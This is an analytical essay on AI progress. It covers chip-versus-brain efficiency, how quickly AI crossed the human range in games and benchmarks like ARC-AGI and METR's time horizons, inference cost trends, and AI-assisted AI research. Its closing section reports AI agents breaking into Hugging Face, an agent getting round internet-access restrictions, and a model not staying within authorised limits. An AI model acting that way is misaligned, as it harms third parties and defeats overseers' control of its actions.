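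Correcting the growth rates makes the forecast much earlier. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. Davidson's model also lets AI speed up AI research, so the same correction wouldn't move Cotra's forecast by exactly 13 years. A rough calculation gives a similar change of about ten years. Alexander puts the increase needed from 2020 at about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes just under 12 years at 10.7 times a year and almost 22 at 3.6.

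Alexander thinks the choice of anchors hardly mattered. The highest and lowest roughly cancel, and keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. He is unsure whether that reflects a sound method or good luck. The model also assigned less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect, because it included almost no uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median to 2040.

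If the corrected growth rate is right, algorithms improve threefold each year and would close the hundredfold gap in training computation she assumed in about four years. Taken literally, her model then implies that AI algorithms caught up with the brain's efficiency around 2024. At the 1.3-fold yearly improvement she assumed, they would catch up around 2038. The 2024 date is deduced from progress on benchmarks, and nobody has tested it by comparing a brain with a machine across everything a person can do.

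### Processors against the brain

The energy used per operation still affects what AI costs to run. Christiano put the V100 chip at 50 trillion FLOP per second (50 TFLOP/s) on 300 watts and the brain at 1,000 TFLOP/s on 20 watts, which makes the brain 300 times as efficient. He thought this ratio was too high, partly because a brain probably needs less numerical precision than the chip provides, and his best guess was that the brain is about 30 times as efficient.

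Nvidia's B200, a type of chip AI companies were installing in 2025, has an advertised peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s at the same 16-bit precision and draws 1,000 watts. Christiano's figure for the V100 was 40 per cent of its advertised peak. At the same percentage of its peak, the B200 would perform 900 TFLOP/s, or 0.9 TFLOP/s per watt, making it 5.4 times as efficient as the V100. The B200 is twice as fast at 8-bit precision. The table compares each chip's efficiency with the brain's, using different estimates of the brain's computation.

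| Brain, FLOP per second | V100, 2017 | B200, 16-bit | B200, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3 times worse | 1.8 times better | 3.6 times better |
| 10^14 | 30 times worse | 6 times worse | 3 times worse |
| 10^15 | 300 times worse | 56 times worse | 28 times worse |
| 10^17 | 30,000 times worse | 5,600 times worse | 2,800 times worse |

At Cotra's central value, the gap has shrunk from 2.5 orders of magnitude to between 1.4 and 1.7. Applying Christiano's other allowances to the B200 would leave a factor of about six. But estimates of the brain's computing power span four orders of magnitude, so the chip may already be more efficient than the brain. The comparison understates the gap, though, because it leaves out the power used by the rest of the computer. A server with eight B200s draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip, which puts the 16-bit gap at a factor of about 100.

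Performance per watt at 16-bit precision rose by about 23 per cent a year between the two chips. At that rate, chips would match the brain's efficiency in the mid-2040s if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, and in the early 2030s if it performs 10^14.

The electricity would still be affordable with a gap of this size. Cotra's system, at 10^16 FLOP per second, would need about 11 of these chips and 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the power of a brain. At Christiano's price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $1 an hour. With the same tenfold adjustment, Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain implies a cost of between one cent and about $100 an hour.

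## What the speed of crossing implies for AI

The argument from past technologies to AI has three steps:

1. Machines that overtook evolved designs took some typical time to go from half the best evolved performance to double it.
2. AI is another such technology, and the human brain is another evolved design.
3. AI will therefore take about that long to go from well below human ability to well above it.

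The first premise is weak because recorded crossing times range from a single step to more than half a century. The second is hard to measure because nobody knows what half of a person's ability would be. Researchers usually look instead at the *human range*, the span from a beginner or average person to the best human. AI has already crossed that range on several tasks, so we can test the conclusion directly against AI's own record.

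### What depends on the answer

Unlike a quick crossing, a slow one would give people time to change jobs, laws and safety rules. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, rapid progress may make it more costly for workers to change occupation and may leave regulators behind. A company with a small technical lead could end up with far more capable systems than anyone else, and engineers would have less time to build safeguards against AI that does not do what people intend.

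Cost matters separately from the speed of crossing. If the first AI system able to do an engineer's job costs 100 times the engineer's wage, outsiders could study a handful of such systems before they became common. If it costs a tenth of the wage, firms will want thousands of copies as soon as there are chips to run them. A long efficiency lag could therefore leave some time to adapt even after a quick crossing, although whoever owned the most chips would get to use these systems first.

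### Board games and pictures

AISafety.info, which writes introductions to AI safety, makes the common argument that AI would pass through the range of human intelligence quickly, because that range may be a small part of what is possible, much as human bodies span a small part of the possible sizes. In most of the completed cases, however, the crossing took decades.

| Task | Machine enters the human range | Machine passes the best people | Years |
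|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1956–61 | 1994 | 33–38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| Labelling images | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

AI Impacts also gives about 20 years for the video game StarCraft, but only from beginner to high professional level.

The dates for draughts are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) relies mostly on Wikipedia, where it found several discrepancies. It measures from Arthur Samuel's program, which appeared on television in 1956, to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley then withdrew because he had cancer, so Chinook took the title without winning the match. In 2007 researchers worked out how to guarantee at least a draw from the opening position, and no player can do better than that against a perfect opponent.

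Elo ratings show how fast chess programs improved. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, counting a draw as half a win. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a human beginner rates about 800 and the highest recorded human rating is 2,882. Programs went from about 800 in 1957 to 2,902 in 2006, or 43 points a year. If performance means the odds of winning, going from half to double a given level is a fourfold improvement, or 241 points. At that rate, this took programs less than six years. Crossing the human range took 49 years because the range is almost nine times as wide as that 241-point gain.

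The rate of progress did not change at the human level either. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3,558, having gained 47 points a year since 2006. Its expected score against the best human ever rated would be about 98 per cent, if computer and human ratings are on the same scale. The starting point is less certain, because it comes from a chart without sources, and another chart shows a machine rated above 1,000 by about 1950. The end date also depends on the test, because Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match nine years before any program was rated above the best human.

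Go programs improved much faster near the top. The first one appeared in 1968. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, uses a Go programmer's estimates to show that programs were better than beginners by 1987. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. That October, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him. That is a lead of about 360 Elo points, which chess programs would have needed eight years to gain.

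For images, the human range is narrow partly because so few people took the test. Five people, a mix of AI Impacts researchers and friends, labelled pictures from the ImageNet collection, with five guesses for each picture. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) takes their median error rate, 19 per cent, as the untrained level. The trained level is the 5.1 per cent error rate of one person who had studied the categories. The best program's error rate was 15.3 per cent in 2012 and 4.5 per cent in 2015. The crossing was quick, but engineers had been working on image recognition for at least 14 years before 2012.

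In *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, Grace (2015) used the history of chess to argue against the idea that AI would pass from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's almost at once. Scott Alexander, who had believed that idea, called her evidence "overall very convincing" in *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*.

Human evolution suggests that progress can instead be abrupt. People are vastly more successful than other hominids, although little evolutionary time separates them, and AI Impacts discusses whether AI might make a similar leap near the human level. But natural selection rewarded survival and offspring, while people's success consists of things like farming and science. A leap in those may have needed only a small change in the underlying abilities. Engineers who aim directly at science could find that progress comes earlier and more gradually.

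### Tests from 2024 to 2026

AI has crossed more recent tests in months. ARC Prize, a foundation, designs puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines. Its first set, ARC-AGI-1, tests whether a system can work out tasks it has not seen before. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI's models took four years to rise from 0 to 5 per cent. In December 2024, a preview of the company's o3 model scored 87.5 per cent.

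That did not carry over to the next test, ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize expected a smart person to score over 95 per cent on it without training, but found that the version of o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 scored under 3 per cent.

Models improved faster on the third set, ARC-AGI-3, in which people can solve every environment. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent on 3 September, passing half the human score within six months of the test's release. Astra also scored 99.9 per cent that day when run with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory of the task, so whether it matched people depends on how much help from software is fair.

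FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5 per cent at the set's launch in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch AI issued a corrected version after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores come from slightly different sets. It is also hard to say when AI passed people on this test, since a mathematician might solve few problems outside their own field.

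Percentages like these make a crossing look faster than it is. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, fits the scores of 782 models with a standard curve from educational testing:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = a × (ability − difficulty)

Here *a* measures how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. A score rises from 5 to 95 per cent when ability rises by 5.9 ÷ *a*. If the problems are about equally hard, *a* is large, and a modest gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. A score cannot go above 100 per cent, so none of these tests could show that a machine was twice as good as a person.

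The choice of tests shortens the crossing further. A new test attracts interest only if current machines fail it, and its designers replace it soon after machines pass. Developers also prepare for well-known tests. For example, OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on three quarters of the public practice puzzles for ARC-AGI-1.

The non-profit METR uses a scale with no top score. It records how long a skilled person takes to do each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and estimates that the length models can handle has doubled every 89 days since 2024. Other groups later estimated a doubling time closer to four months. At these rates, models go from half the length of a given task to twice its length in two doublings, or about six to eight months.

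One could take an eight-hour working day as the human level. GPT-5 reached just under half of that. METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in March 2026, so AI went from about half a working day to at least two in about seven months at most. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks, so the scale does have a ceiling. A correction in March also lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 50 per cent success rate is a generous definition of parity, because a person who completed only half of a day's tasks would not count as a competent employee.

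### What the first machines to match people cost

The o3 preview came close to human performance on ARC-AGI-1 at a very high price. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

| Solver | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle | Relative to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, smaller run, December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 | 5 times |
| o3 preview, larger run, December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 900 times |
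| Gemini 3.1 Pro, by July 2026 | 98% | $0.52 | a tenth |

The larger run made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, compared with six in the smaller run. It used 172 times as much computing and scored 12 percentage points higher.

OpenAI never sold this version of o3, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost using another model's price, which it has changed more than once. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, gives the original cost of the smaller run on 400 public puzzles as $6,677, or $17 per puzzle. At the price ARC Prize adopted in December 2025, the same run would cost about $22 per puzzle. These revisions do not change the comparison with people much.

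The last row of the table comes from ARC Prize's verified results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Within 19 months of the o3 preview, a machine was both better at the test and cheaper than a person. Aeroplanes took roughly 30 to 80 years after matching birds' speed to match their efficiency, but that comparison is based on energy rather than money. A person uses only a few cents' worth of energy on a puzzle, and Gemini's $0.52 has to cover chips, staff and profit as well as electricity. The model may still use more energy than a brain.

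How typical this fall in price is depends on the measure. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It attributes about a factor of 3 to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Emberson and Roodman, whom Zhu cites, estimate a factor of 13.

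Zhu's own index falls much more slowly, by about 40 per cent a year (a factor of 1.7) between January 2025 and July 2026. It measures the price per token at constant quality across the whole market, whereas the other studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. This difference in method doesn't fully explain the gap, because when Zhu followed the cheapest capable models in the same data, their price per token fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year. Half of the index's overall fall came in two months, and prices did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

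The table shows how long each rate would take to bring the o3 preview down to the price of a person.

| Yearly fall in price | Smaller run, 5 times a person | Larger run, 900 times a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (Zhu) | 3.2 years | 13 years |
| 5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, low) | 1.0 year | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, high) | 0.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 13-fold (Emberson and Roodman) | 0.6 years | 2.7 years |

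Employers pay for finished work, and the price of a finished task may not fall even when the price per token does, because newer models may use more tokens. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen, and has withdrawn the result reported in the paper's first version. The data contain only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's estimate, which is too little to confirm or refute the thirteenfold fall.

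Although existing AI abilities get cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the most advanced models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models are bigger and do more reasoning. The first system to match people at a harder task may therefore be as expensive to run as the o3 preview was, even if the price then drops quickly.

### Whether passing a test means doing a job

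ARC Prize did not regard the o3 preview as generally intelligent, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. Many people object more broadly that a machine can pass any number of tests and still be unable to do a job.

A satirical essay from 2022 applies this objection to aeroplanes. Its narrator concludes that birds' jobs are safe and that aircraft will never change war or travel, because no aeroplane has ever thrown a goat off a cliff and eaten it, as an eagle can, or pushed a rival's eggs out of a nest, as a cuckoo chick does. Aircraft changed both war and travel while remaining very bad at most of what birds do.

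So a technology can transform the world without matching evolution in general. But aeroplanes did this mostly by doing things that birds had never done for people, such as carrying passengers across oceans. A machine that replaces an accountant has to take over existing work instead. It must handle every part of the job, including the parts nobody has written a test for, so the replacement has to wait for the part that takes longest to automate.

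A crossing on tests can be well under way before most employers notice any effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three. The survey doesn't measure how much the systems can do, because many firms may be slow to adopt AI.

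Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Machines are likely to improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Even within AI research, their abilities are uneven. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. A single date for "human-level AI" would hide such gaps, which may last for years.

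### AI that helps to build AI

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, whereas aeroplanes do not help design their successors. If this help speeds up progress, AI could cross the human range faster than we would expect from older technologies, since doubling the growth rate halves the crossing time.

The companies report rapid growth in this kind of work:

- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026.
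- Anthropic later said that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. It used its own models to make that estimate.
- In April, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025.
- OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months.
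- In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in on over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

None of these figures says how much faster AI is improving as a result. Code is only one input to research, and a 100-fold rise from a tiny share can still leave a small one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number, and multiply three quantities:

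1. The return to research is how much algorithms improve for each 1 per cent of extra research effort. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort also tripled, so they set this at 1.
2. The response of ability to algorithms is about 6.5. An improvement of 1 per cent in algorithms adds roughly 0.065 points to the index.
3. The response of research to ability, x, is how much one extra point on the index raises research productivity.

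Acceleration sustains itself if 1 × 6.5 × x is greater than 1, where x is the proportional gain in research productivity from each extra point on the index. Each point would therefore have to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

Nobody has measured x directly. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. The benefit had been close to zero in early 2025, and Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since then. On these figures, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent (ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087). To reach the threshold over those 16 points, Claude would have had to make research about 11 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

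The fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and with those figures the same calculation gives only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Engineers' work is also only part of research, much of which consists of running experiments on scarce chips. In 2024, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

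An error in the other direction could reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold. If only that figure is changed, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of 9 per cent. Research effort has probably also been growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation helps to organise the question, but the data cannot yet show whether AI is above or below the threshold.

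Feedback below the threshold still adds to progress. At 9 per cent a point, the product is 0.56, so an improvement of 1 per cent in algorithms leads to another 0.56 per cent, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. On these assumptions, AI's help would eventually more than double the progress that human researchers and new chips produce, without causing runaway growth.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model and warns against judging feedback by the speed of progress. Progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and self-amplification can start before progress visibly speeds up. It can also arise across an industry when companies share improvements, even if no single company has reached the threshold, so it might not show up in Anthropic's figures alone.

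Even a real acceleration might be brief. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step free would halve the total cost, and further progress would then depend on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. AI might then improve quickly at mathematics and programming but slowly at messier work.

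### Pauses and politics

People can also choose to slow down. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In late September it said it would pause all other training and use of its most capable models where tools were involved, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. It also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, because in tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

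Two weeks is only 6 to 8 per cent of the six to eight months that AI takes to go from half to double on METR's scale. To stretch those months to the 10 to 13 years aeroplanes took to cross the swift's speed, the whole industry would have to progress more slowly for years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies and governments to coordinate on the pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. President Trump said the United States was not going to slow down.

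Local opposition may slow AI progress more than national policy does. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress continues to depend on more chips, delays in building data centres will slow it, whether or not anyone intends that.

AI can keep improving while companies pause releases. If they keep their best models private, the public record will show AI reaching each level later than it did, just as official speed records did for aeroplanes, and people outside the companies will have less warning than the published dates suggest.
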